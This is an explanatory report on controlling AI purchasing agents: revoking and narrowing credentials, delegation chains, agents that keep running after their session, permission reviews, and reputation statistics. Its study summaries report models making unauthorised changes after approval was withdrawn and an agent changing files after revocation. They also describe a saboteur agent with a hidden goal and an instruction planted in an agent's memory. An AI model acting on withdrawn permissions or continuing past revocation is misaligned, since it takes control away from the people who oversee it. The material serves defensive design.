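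**Asking the issuer at each use.** The payment service sends every token it receives to the issuer, which replies with the token's current status, so a new limit takes effect as soon as the manager saves it. Websites used a similar system, OCSP, for their certificates, but it put a heavy load on issuers. Let's Encrypt's *OCSP service has reached end of life* (2025) reports a peak of about 340 billion requests a month, or well over 100,000 a second. The requests could also reveal to the issuer which websites people visited. Similarly, an outside issuer of agent tokens could learn whom a company buys from and when.

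If the issuer doesn't answer, the relying party must either refuse a credential that is probably valid or accept one it hasn't checked. Browsers that did the check generally accepted the certificate when no answer came, so an attacker who could intercept the traffic could defeat the check by blocking the request. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, concludes that browsers either skipped the check or performed it in a way that made nobody safer. A payment service can be stricter, because delaying an order does less harm than preventing a browser from opening websites.

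**Published lists.** The issuer assigns each credential a position in a string of bits, changes the bit at that position when it revokes the credential, and publishes the signed string. Relying parties download the string every few minutes. IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) standardises this method. At one bit each, a million credentials take 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer can see who downloads the list, but not which credential they are checking.

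A single bit cannot express a new limit, so the company would have to revoke the $20,000 credential and issue one for $10,000. It should revoke the old one first, or the agent will briefly have two valid credentials and may present the one with the higher limit. When the issuer is unreachable, a relying party can temporarily use its last copy of the list. Ratify, a project for verifying delegations to agents, recommends that services refresh the list every 60 seconds, keep using an old copy for at most five minutes, and then refuse requests.

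**Pushed messages.** The issuer sends a signed message to every relying party as soon as something changes. This is fast and creates little traffic, but the issuer must know whom to notify, which is easy inside a company but difficult when an agent has shown its credential to dozens of suppliers. A relying party that has lost its connection may also assume that nothing has been revoked, unless the issuer sends regular messages to show that the connection works.

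| Method | Longest delay | Load | What the issuer learns | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | One token lifetime | One renewal per agent per lifetime | Which agents are active, and often which service they use | Agents stop as their tokens expire |
| Asking at each use | Almost none | One request per action | Every use | Refuse everything or accept unchecked credentials |
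| Published list | Publication interval plus refresh interval | One download per relying party per interval | Who downloads the list | Use the old copy up to an age limit |
| Pushed messages | Seconds if they arrive; otherwise until the credential expires | One message per change per relying party | Little about use, but it needs a list of relying parties | Revocations go unnoticed |

A revocation message can also arrive without taking effect. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates six stages: the issuer records the revocation, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the message; the gateways apply it; and the agent's actions stop having effects. A gateway is a program that passes an agent's calls on to a tool.

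They tested this on 16 cloud machines with two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. In the fault condition, they stopped one receiver from forwarding revocations to its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored each message, so delivery looked successful to the sender. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls went through. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the gateways they cut off, so this proportion doesn't show how common such faults are.

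A second test used an agent that could react to each result. Over 20 runs with the fault, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation, and 145 of them changed files or data. In 20 runs without the fault, the gateways blocked all 31 calls made after the revocation. A company should wait for confirmation from every gateway and check the affected files and accounts before treating a revocation as complete.

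### How many actions get through

If a withdrawn permission keeps working for at most T seconds and the agent acts every a seconds, the agent can take up to T/a actions after the withdrawal. It can reach this maximum when the company withdraws the permission just after the agent has received a token. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the token has on average half its lifetime left, so the agent can take half as many actions on average.

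For an agent that acts every two seconds:

| Arrangement | Maximum actions after withdrawal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 1,800 | 900 |
| 5-minute token | 150 | 75 |
| Status list, refreshed every 10 minutes | 300 | 150 |
| The same list, if the issuer also publishes only every 10 minutes | 600 | 300 |

The last row is easy to overlook. A relying party may download the list just before the issuer publishes a new one, and then wait another ten minutes before downloading again.

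Shorter delays require more traffic. With 10,000 such agents, asking the issuer at each use takes 5,000 requests a second. Renewing 60-minute tokens takes about three requests a second, and renewing 5-minute tokens takes about 33. If a hundred relying parties each download a list every ten minutes, together they make one request every six seconds.

Pushed messages reduce the average much more than the maximum. If 99% arrive immediately and the rest never do, the average with 60-minute tokens falls from 900 actions to about 9, but the maximum is still 1,800. Combining pushed messages with short-lived tokens is therefore sensible.

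These numbers matter most for agents that perform many small actions. An agent buying servers can do all the damage with one payment. The negotiation in the Gradient Institute's example, by contrast, lasted for days, so even a 60-minute token would probably have been renewed with the new limit before the deal closed.

### Between the check and the payment

A permission can change between a check and the action that follows it. For example, the payment service may check the limit with the issuer at 14:00:00, the manager may cut the limit a second later, and the payment may go out at 14:00:02. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gap can be much longer with agents, because a model may read an approval and then spend an hour on other steps before acting on it.

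Outdated approvals have caused faults in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about faults, all since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did.

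Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks. The prompt allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the first step, the test software withdrew the approval or changed a fact the approval depended on. Some runs gave the agent no signal, some included a notice, and some provided a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change.

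| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. The "no signal" column is partly an unfair test, because in many of those runs the models had no way to discover the change. But the agents could have seen 14 of the changes with their ordinary tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made unauthorised changes in 8 of those 14 cases.

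The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, in 34 of 36 runs. Notices also have to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in that column, it had sent the final change along with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. So a company should notify its agents when their permissions change, but shouldn't rely on them to check.

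The payment service should instead check the permission and make the payment in one atomic step, like the shared budget counter described earlier. This prevented every unauthorised change in the study, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the researchers' scoring applied the same rule. The added delay is more informative, and it averaged less than a millisecond per action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes a related fix on the agent's side, which merges the checking and acting tools so that the model cannot pause between the two steps.

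An atomic step is harder to arrange when different organisations control the approval and the action. The approval service can then issue a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact payment. If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and each clock is within one second of the correct time, the payment can happen at most 32 seconds after the reservation is issued. However, the reservation remains valid during that time even if the manager withdraws the approval.

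The service must also check the right facts. The supplier might correct a spelling mistake in its quote or raise the price, and either change produces a new version of the document. A check that rejects every new version would block the order even if only the spelling had changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, favour checking the facts that make the action acceptable, here the price, the goods and the payee.

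The facts a service checks before acting must all belong to the same approval. Suppose Dana approves a quote, approves a revised one, and then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. If the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current quote, the first approval will pass one check and the second will pass the other. The service will then pay, although no live approval covers the revised quote.

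### Withdrawal along a chain

Withdrawing one agent's permission may not stop the agents it has delegated to. Suppose the purchasing agent delegates to a shipping agent, which delegates to a customs agent, and each can issue 60-minute tokens to the next. At 10:00 the company stops renewing the purchasing agent's token.

1. The purchasing agent renewed its token at 9:55, so it can work until 10:55.
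2. At 10:50 it gives the shipping agent a token that lasts until 11:50.
3. At 11:45 the shipping agent gives the customs agent a token that lasts until 12:45.

The customs agent can therefore still be working 2 hours and 45 minutes after the withdrawal. Under the intersection rule, no token may expire later than the one it derives from, so all three agents would stop by 10:55. *AIP* enforces this rule by rejecting any delegation that extends the expiry time.

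Revoking the purchasing agent's token directly doesn't solve the problem either, because OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time and leaves sub-agents' tokens valid (Chen and Su, 2026). Chen and Su's proposed extension is a draft that expires on 29 October 2026. Until something like it is in wide use, the company has to either record and revoke every token in the chain or have services check the whole chain. Ratify checks the whole chain by looking up a revocation list for every link.

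Another option is a heartbeat. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that require a sub-agent to keep obtaining fresh proof that its parent is still running. If the company stops the parent, the proofs stop too, and the sub-agent soon loses its access. The same happens if the parent crashes, so this method suits jobs that can safely restart.

Sometimes a sub-agent should continue part of its work. Suppose the shipping agent also handles returns for the customer-service agent. Revoking the shipping agent's credential would stop returns as well, but if the company leaves the credential alone, the agent might deliver the cancelled servers under the permission it has for returns. *VERA* (2026) argues that systems should be able to revoke one delegation between two agents, which ordinary certificate revocation cannot do because it cancels whole credentials.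 Each task would also need a record of the delegation that authorised it, so that the company can tell which deliveries to stop.

### Agents that outlive their session

Dana might start the purchase in a chat window, close her laptop and assume that the agent has stopped. By then it may have queued an order, scheduled a nightly price check and reserved stock at the supplier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares the signs that people commonly take as proof that an agent has stopped.

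| Sign | What it shows | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service accepts a cancellation | It has tried to cancel the task, or will try | Subtasks, prepared orders and messages already sent |
| The process exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, queues and scheduled jobs |
| The issuer revokes the token | That token no longer works where services check it | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs that have already passed their check |

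Even in the main agent protocols, a request to cancel a task does not guarantee that all work on it stops immediately. A2A defines cancellation as an attempt, and in MCP a cancellation may take time to reach every part of a task.

Zhu and Wang propose that the company first retire the original permission, so that nobody can issue new tokens under it. Every service that can cause an effect, such as the payment service or the supplier's order system, then blocks anything that depends on the old permission. The company also accounts for each queued message, timer and reservation. The result is "stopped", "still running" or "unknown", and a service that doesn't reply counts as unknown. Work that has another valid permission can continue only after explicitly switching to it.

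In their tests, a scheduled action still went ahead after cancellation alone, or after they retired the permission without installing barriers. It failed once the barriers were in place. The tests were a few scripted runs that used no outside companies' services. In practice, the buyer could install a barrier in its own payment service but would have to persuade the supplier to install one. If an uncooperative supplier has already scheduled an action, the buyer can only cancel the order in writing and refuse to pay.

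Some agents are supposed to keep working after their user logs out. An agent that checks prices every night, for example, shouldn't depend on an employee's login, because it would fail when that employee goes on holiday. It should have its own delegation with a named owner and an end date, and the company should renew it only if somebody still wants the price checks.

### Reviewing standing permissions

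The methods so far work only after somebody has decided to withdraw a permission. Nobody may make that decision about a permission they have forgotten, so companies also need to review the ones that remain in force from month to month. A review of the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Permission | Owner | Last use | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 | Dana | Yesterday | Office hardware | Keep |
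| Create new supplier accounts | Dana | Never | Unknown; part of a standard template | Remove |
| Edit the old product catalogue | An employee who left in March | Seven months ago | A finished project | Remove |
| File the annual equipment report | Dana | Eleven months ago | Tax records | Keep, but enable only in January |

The reviewer first checks whether the permission's owner is still there. If that person has left, a manager should either name a new owner or suspend the permission. The owner then states what the permission is for, and the reviewer compares the agent's permissions with the logs to find any it has never used. This comparison works only if each agent has its own key. The date a permission was last used is a useful guide, but it isn't enough reason to delete the permission, as the annual report shows. Suspending a doubtful permission for a month before deleting it gives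 anyone who depends on it time to object.

There is little independent research on how often organisations find agents that have no owner or more permissions than they need. *Delegation Without Escalation* cites an audit by the vendor Grantex of 30 popular open-source agent projects, which found that 93% used API keys with unlimited scope and none could revoke access for a single agent. This is weak evidence about companies, because a firm may add its own controls when it deploys such a project, and a vendor has an interest in finding problems.

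The number of accounts is probably a bigger obstacle than any individual review. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million machine identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Machine identities include ordinary programs as well as agents. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have 144,000 to review, which at one minute each would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A company of that size should make permissions expire by default and ask owners to renew them, so that forgotten permissions end without a review. Reviewers can then concentrate on the few permissions that allow large payments, access to confidential data or further delegation.

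## Estimating an agent's reliability from direct observation

The buyer can get evidence that the supplier will send the right servers on time only from the supplier's conduct, not from a valid, current permission. It might start with a few small orders and record how they go. It then has to estimate from that record how the next order will go, which is a problem in statistics more than in computer security.

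### What to record

After a few weeks, the buyer's record of the supplier's agent might look like this:

| Order | Stakes | Outcome | How the buyer verified it | Agent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 network cables | $200 | Correct and on time | Staff counted and tested them | 2.1 |
| 4 memory modules | $900 | Correct, but two days late | Staff installed them | 2.1 |
| Quotes for 40 products | No money yet | Two prices wrong | Code compared them with the printed catalogue | 2.1 |
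| 1 server | $4,600 | On time; quality unknown | Staff switched it on but have not run it under load | 2.2 |

The record should include the task and the stakes, because successfully buying $200 of cables is weak evidence that an agent can be relied on to buy $20,000 of servers. It should also show what went wrong and how badly, since a buyer may accept late deliveries but not wrong bank details. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would have an excellent average.

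The verification column separates deliveries that staff have counted from deliveries that only the supplier's agent has reported. If the buyer doesn't know the result yet, it should write "unknown" and not count the order as a success. The version column is usually approximate, because the buyer can't see which model the supplier runs. The buyer can at least copy the version number from the Agent Card and note any change the supplier announces.

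The buyer should also record deals that fell through. If the supplier's agent accepts orders and cancels them whenever stock is short, a record of only its completed orders will look perfect.

### Reputation and trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each party sets for a particular context. Two buyers can therefore read the same history and reasonably decide differently. If about 6% of a supplier's orders fail completely, a buyer's expected loss is $12 on a $200 order and $1,200 on a $20,000 order, so the buyer might accept the first without checks and refuse the second.

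A shared reputation can combine the buyer's own record with other customers' ratings, some of which may be false. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design in which each agent stores its first-hand ratings separately from what others report. The buyer should do the same, because it can vouch only for its own observations.

### From a record to an estimate

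The simplest estimate is the fraction of orders that went well. If an agent's first five orders all go well, this estimate is 100%, which is too confident. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a better estimate for online marketplaces, and many systems for AI agents now use it.

Suppose the supplier fills each order correctly with some fixed probability p. The buyer knows nothing about p, so it starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). One can picture p as a marker dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each order is another random point on the line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker, which happens with probability p.

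After r successes and s failures, there are r + s + 1 points on the line, including the marker, and they divide it into r + s + 2 gaps. The buyer knows only which side of the marker each point is on, so the next point is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps. Of these, r + 1 are to the left of the marker. The probability that the next order succeeds is therefore

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of p is after the evidence, and this formula gives its mean. With no orders at all, the estimate is 1/2. Two suppliers with longer records compare as follows:

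| Record | Fraction that succeeded | Beta estimate | The true rate is above this with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 successes, 0 failures | 100% | 6/7 = 0.857 | 0.61 |
| 48 successes, 2 failures | 96% | 49/52 = 0.942 | 0.88 |

The second supplier is the better choice, although it has failed twice and the first has never failed. Jøsang and Ismail also allow partial success, so a correct but late order could count as half a success and half a failure.

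Under the uniform prior, a stranger is as likely to fail as to succeed. This seems too pessimistic for an established company and may be too optimistic in a marketplace full of fraud. If about 90% of the buyer's first orders from new suppliers have gone well, the buyer could instead use (r + 18) / (r + s + 20), which starts at 0.9 and rises to 0.92 after five successes. The choice of prior matters a good deal after five orders, but it has very little effect by the time there have been five hundred.

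### How many clean orders it takes

Suppose the supplier claims that fewer than 1% of its orders fail. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n orders in a row without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. For 100 orders this is 37%, so such a run would be common. The chance first drops below 5% at 299 orders, so the buyer needs to see that many without a failure before it can accept the claim at 95% confidence.

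| Claimed failure rate | Orders needed with no failures | Orders needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,700 |

As a rule of thumb, n orders without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. A company that orders hardware once a month would need 25 years to place the 300 orders that support a claim of less than 1%, and the supplier would have replaced its agent many times by then.

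The beta estimate can hide this, because it reaches 0.99 after only 98 orders without a failure, when there is still a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1%. Direct observation is much better at identifying bad suppliers than at confirming excellent ones. A supplier that fails 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of completing ten orders without a failure.

### When the assumptions fail

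These calculations make four assumptions, all of which can fail in a real purchase: the buyer sees every outcome, orders are independent, the tasks are alike, and the supplier behaves the same way whatever is at stake.

Some failures go unnoticed, for instance when a supplier sells used parts as new. If the buyer detects only half of all failures, 300 orders with no detected failures show that the true failure rate is below 2%, not 1%. Better inspection may therefore be more useful than further orders.

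Orders often fail together because they depend on the same stock database or software update. If the 300 orders came in 30 batches and each batch succeeded or failed as a whole, the buyer has only 30 observations and can claim only that the failure rate is under 10%.

Differences between tasks can make an average success rate misleading. Rabanser and colleagues repeat each task several times and compute (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency. An agent that always succeeds at eight kinds of task and always fails at two has the same 80% average as an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at all ten, but the first scores 1 and the second 0.36. A buyer can use the first agent safely by avoiding the two kinds of task it fails, whereas the second can fail at any of the ten. They also applied twelve measures of reliability to 15 models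 and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

The buyer should therefore count each kind of task separately, although this makes the samples smaller. Fifty clean orders split evenly across five kinds of task leave ten of each, too few to rule out a 25% failure rate for any one kind.

The assumption about stakes is the most dangerous one, because a dishonest supplier can violate it on purpose. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and praising each other. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

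Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight. This prevents many successful cable orders from outweighing one failed server order, but it also overstates the amount of evidence. With one unit of weight per $1,000, a single successful $20,000 order counts as 20 successes and gives an estimate of 21/22, or 0.955. Keeping separate counts for small and large orders avoids this problem. Even so, no number of honest small orders can rule out fraud on the first large one, so the buyer also has to limit what it can lose on that order.

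### Pooling the records of several copies

If 50 copies of the supplier's sales agent each handled a few orders a week, together they would soon handle 300. The buyer can combine their records if the copies use the same model, instructions and tools, do the same kind of task, and start each conversation without memories of earlier ones, because it then makes no difference which copy answers. If the copies keep memories, they may start to behave differently, for example because a customer has planted an instruction in one copy's memory.

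Which records to combine also depends on the type of failure. Suppose three suppliers rent the same sales agent from a software firm. A buyer can reasonably pool their records of misread requests, since the shared software probably caused those mistakes. It should keep their records of late deliveries separate, because those depend on each supplier's warehouse. For the same reason, a supplier's delivery record is still useful after the supplier switches to a different agent.

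Records from similar but not identical deployments can count at a lower weight. Suppose the same product has handled 90 orders correctly and 10 wrongly at another supplier. At a fifth of the normal weight, these orders add 18 successes and 2 failures. Together with five correct orders from the supplier itself, the estimate is (18 + 5 + 1) / (25 + 2), or 0.889. No formula gives the right weight, so the buyer has to judge it by how well one deployment's record has predicted another's.

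Pooling observations across copies of one model makes the problem of independence worse, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 unrelated agents each misread 1% of requests, about one of them will misread any given request. But when 100 copies share the same 1% of mistakes, they all fail on those requests and all succeed on the rest. A buyer that tried 99 easy requests on every copy would record 9,900 successes, which would be little better evidence of reliability than 99 successes from a single copy.

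Even different models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both got wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that OpenAI and Anthropic models share confident mistakes, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

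These results come mostly from multiple-choice tests, where models have only a few ways to be wrong, so errors in a free-form negotiation may coincide less often. A buyer that wants a second model to check the first one's orders can measure how often the two make the same error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If at least one model errs on 20 of 500 test orders and both make the same error on 12, the result is 0.6. Comparing the two models' answers would miss those 12 errors because the answers match.

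### Raising and lowering an agent's level in SAFEFLOW

An estimate of an agent's reliability is useful only with a rule for acting on it. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for agents that handle sensitive information. Every agent and every piece of information has a numbered level. Lower numbers mean more trusted agents or more sensitive information, so an agent at level 2 can't see information at level 1.

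An agent loses trust immediately after a single violation. If it leaks information at level 1, for example, the system moves it to level 2, where it can no longer see such information. Promotion is slower. A verifier, which is a language model with a higher trust level than any agent, examines the agent's last 100 operations and computes a beta estimate with a uniform prior. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, such as 0.98, the agent moves up one level. Moving up two or more levels requires a longer window, such as 150 or 200 operations. Because the window moves forward, good conduct from long ago doesn't count toward promotion.

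The 0.98 threshold is less strict than it looks. If every operation has a weight of 1, an agent passes after 49 clean operations, because its score is then 50/51, just over 0.98. The chance that its true rate of clean operations is below 0.98 is still 36%. An agent with 99 clean operations and one violation also passes, with a score of 100/102.

Li and colleagues give operations on more sensitive information more weight, using the formula w = c · e^(−k · level), but do not specify the constants c and k. These constants can matter more than the threshold. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, an operation at level 2 has a weight of 0.37, and even 100 clean operations at that level give an estimate of only 0.974, so an agent that does only such work can never earn a promotion. With c = 10, five clean operations at level 0 are enough for a promotion.

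Requiring a minimum number of observations as well as a minimum score would prevent such quick promotions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, uses both to assign agents to tiers. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) instead gives failures extra weight. In its example, each failure counts three times, so an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. This is a reasonable precaution, but the score is no longer a success rate, so a buyer who used it to calculate expected losses would overestimate them.

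### Whether language models use a record well

The purchasing agent could also read the record and judge the supplier for itself. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could pick the most reliable of four peers from their past answers. Most models did so more than 90% of the time on one set of questions. On a harder set, large models scored above 85%, but two small ones scored only 40% to 52.5%, where guessing would score 25%. Ordinary code can count the successes in a record without this variation between models.

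Acting on an estimate is harder for models. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) had five agents negotiate 20 deals in a row. Each deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent had the secret goal of preventing a deal. In one version, after each negotiation, every agent reported the good and bad conduct it had seen, and code turned the reports into beta estimates.

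In the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in about 90% to 95% of assessments. But that score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting value of 0.5, because the agents reported far less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. A system that excluded only agents with scores below 0.4 would have kept the saboteur.

Simply showing the agents their scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores, Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 68.5% of negotiations in one setting, compared with 45.5% without any scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately but benefited much less. A buyer should therefore specify what happens after a low score, such as requiring a person's approval, and enforce this in code.

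### Chen's verification game

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, published in June, measured trust by how much an agent pays to check a teammate's work. In the game, four agents must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password, and starts with four coins. In every round, an agent can do one of three things:

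- Pass.
- Pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
- Volunteer a password.

A correct password frees every surviving agent. A wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and the others score nothing. Checking an answer therefore reduces the score an agent can get, but trusting a wrong answer or waiting can get the agent killed.

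Agents A, B and C all used the model under test. Agent D was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. The other agents could see which agents endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. Nobody told them when D was wrong, so they had to infer its mistakes from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death.

Some models are more cautious than others regardless of what their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which could reason normally within a game but carried nothing over to the next. Chen counted checking less than this baseline as trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game for the six model snapshots (dated releases).

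| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models reduced their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking barely changed. Chen calls the effect in GPT-5.4 mini weak, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant.

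The reduction in checks is better evidence of trust in the whole team than of trust in D. Sonnet, for instance, directed 24% of its checks at D both without memory and after a run of correct answers. D's record mattered more once it included a failure. After D made one mistake in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. Opus responded to the mistake by checking the whole team more than it did when D was always right, while Sonnet's checking stayed the same.

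Chen also varied the timing of failures. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so clustering the failures mainly changed whom these models checked. The effect also depended on when the cluster came. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, although this average includes the three games before the first failure.

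A beta estimate that doesn't discount older observations ignores the order of events, so two failures in eleven games give 10/13, or 0.77, whether the failures are consecutive or scattered. Chen suggests that the models remember events as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row more easily become "D is unreliable". This may not be good judgement, because two failures in a row may come from one temporary fault that somebody has since fixed, while scattered failures suggest a lasting problem. Here the second scattered failure was also more recent than the consecutive ones.

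GPT-5.1 earned the most coins under every schedule, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. Across all games in the schedules where D made at least one mistake, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. This is plausible where delay is harmful, but the size of the effect depends on the game's rules, under which one check uses up a quarter of an agent's coins and hesitating can be fatal. A hardware buyer can usually wait a day, and confirming a bank account costs very little compared with a $20,000 payment.

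The samples were also small, with five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each schedule with failures. Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive and limits the claims to these six snapshots. The puzzles involved only one- and two-digit arithmetic.

For a buyer, the most important limitation is that D followed a script, so it didn't start cheating when the others stopped checking, as a dishonest supplier might. GPT-5.1 did best against D partly because it checked so rarely, but such a supplier could easily exploit that habit.

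## Using reports from others when some are fabricated

When the purchasing agent first deals with a supplier, it has no orders of its own to learn from, and even regular customers rarely have enough. One customer ordering monthly would take 25 years to build a record of 300 orders, while 50 such customers would take only six months. The purchasing agent therefore has good reason to ask other customers, which gives a dishonest supplier an incentive to invent customers who vouch for it.

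Suppose a supplier has cheated three customers, and each of them reports it. The supplier's operator then creates 50 accounts, each of which reports one successful order. A buyer that applies the beta formula to all the reports gets (50 + 1) / (50 + 3 + 2), or 0.927, and will probably place the order. If the buyer knew that one principal was behind all 50 accounts, it could count them as one report and get (1 + 1) / (1 + 3 + 2), or 0.333. If it also knew that this principal operated the supplier, it would ignore the 50 reports and get 0.2.

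Discarding unusual reports would make matters worse here, because it would remove the three honest complaints, which disagree with the other 50 reports.

### Weighting reports by the reporter's past accuracy

A better filter asks how accurate each reporter has been before. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) proposed a well-known method in *TRAVOS*. It works roughly like this:

1. The buyer starts with its own record of the supplier. If that gives a confident enough estimate, it asks nobody else.
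2. Otherwise it asks other customers how many of their orders succeeded and failed.
3. For each reporter, it finds earlier suppliers that the reporter rated about as highly, and checks how its own orders with them went.
4. It calculates how likely the new report is to be accurate, and shrinks the report towards "no information" accordingly.

For example, a reporter claims 48 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimate of 0.942. The buyer has previously placed ten orders with suppliers for which this reporter's estimate was between 0.8 and 1, and eight went well. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the true success rate of those orders is between 0.8 and 1 is 38%. TRAVOS moves the mean and the spread only 38% of the way from the uniform prior to the reporter's claim. The adjusted report is equivalent to about 2.4 successes and 0.7 failures, so the 50 reported orders count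 as about three. If only two of the ten orders had gone well, the report would have almost no weight.

This works well among customers who share several suppliers, but is much weaker against new accounts. If the buyer sorts estimates into five equal ranges, a reporter with no history gets a weight of one fifth. When all 53 reporters in the earlier example are strangers, TRAVOS reduces the estimate from 0.927 to 0.756, which is still far too high. A buyer could give strangers no weight, but would then lose the three honest complaints too.

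### Spreading trust through a network

A buyer that has never dealt with a reporter may know another agent that has. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) designed for file-sharing networks, uses these indirect links to score agents. Each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents that have served it well. An agent's score depends on how much trust other agents give it and on those agents' own scores. In each round of the calculation, a fixed share of all trust also goes to a few agents that everybody trusts from the start.

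Suppose A, B and C trade with one another, A is the agent trusted from the start, and 20% of trust returns to it each round. They divide their trust as follows:

| Trust from | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | – |

At the start, A has a score of 1 and the others have 0. In the first round, B receives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, C receives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 returns to A. In the second round, A has 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.6, while B has 0.12 and C has 0.28. Further rounds bring the scores to 0.49 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.22 for C. These scores can rank agents, but they are shares of the total trust rather than success rates.

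Now C creates a second identity, D, and the two give all their trust to each other. Trust from A and B still reaches C, but it flows back to A only through the 20% return. The scores become 0.26 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.32 for C and 0.26 for D. C now scores higher than A without serving anybody better, and its total share, counting both identities, has risen from 0.22 to 0.58.

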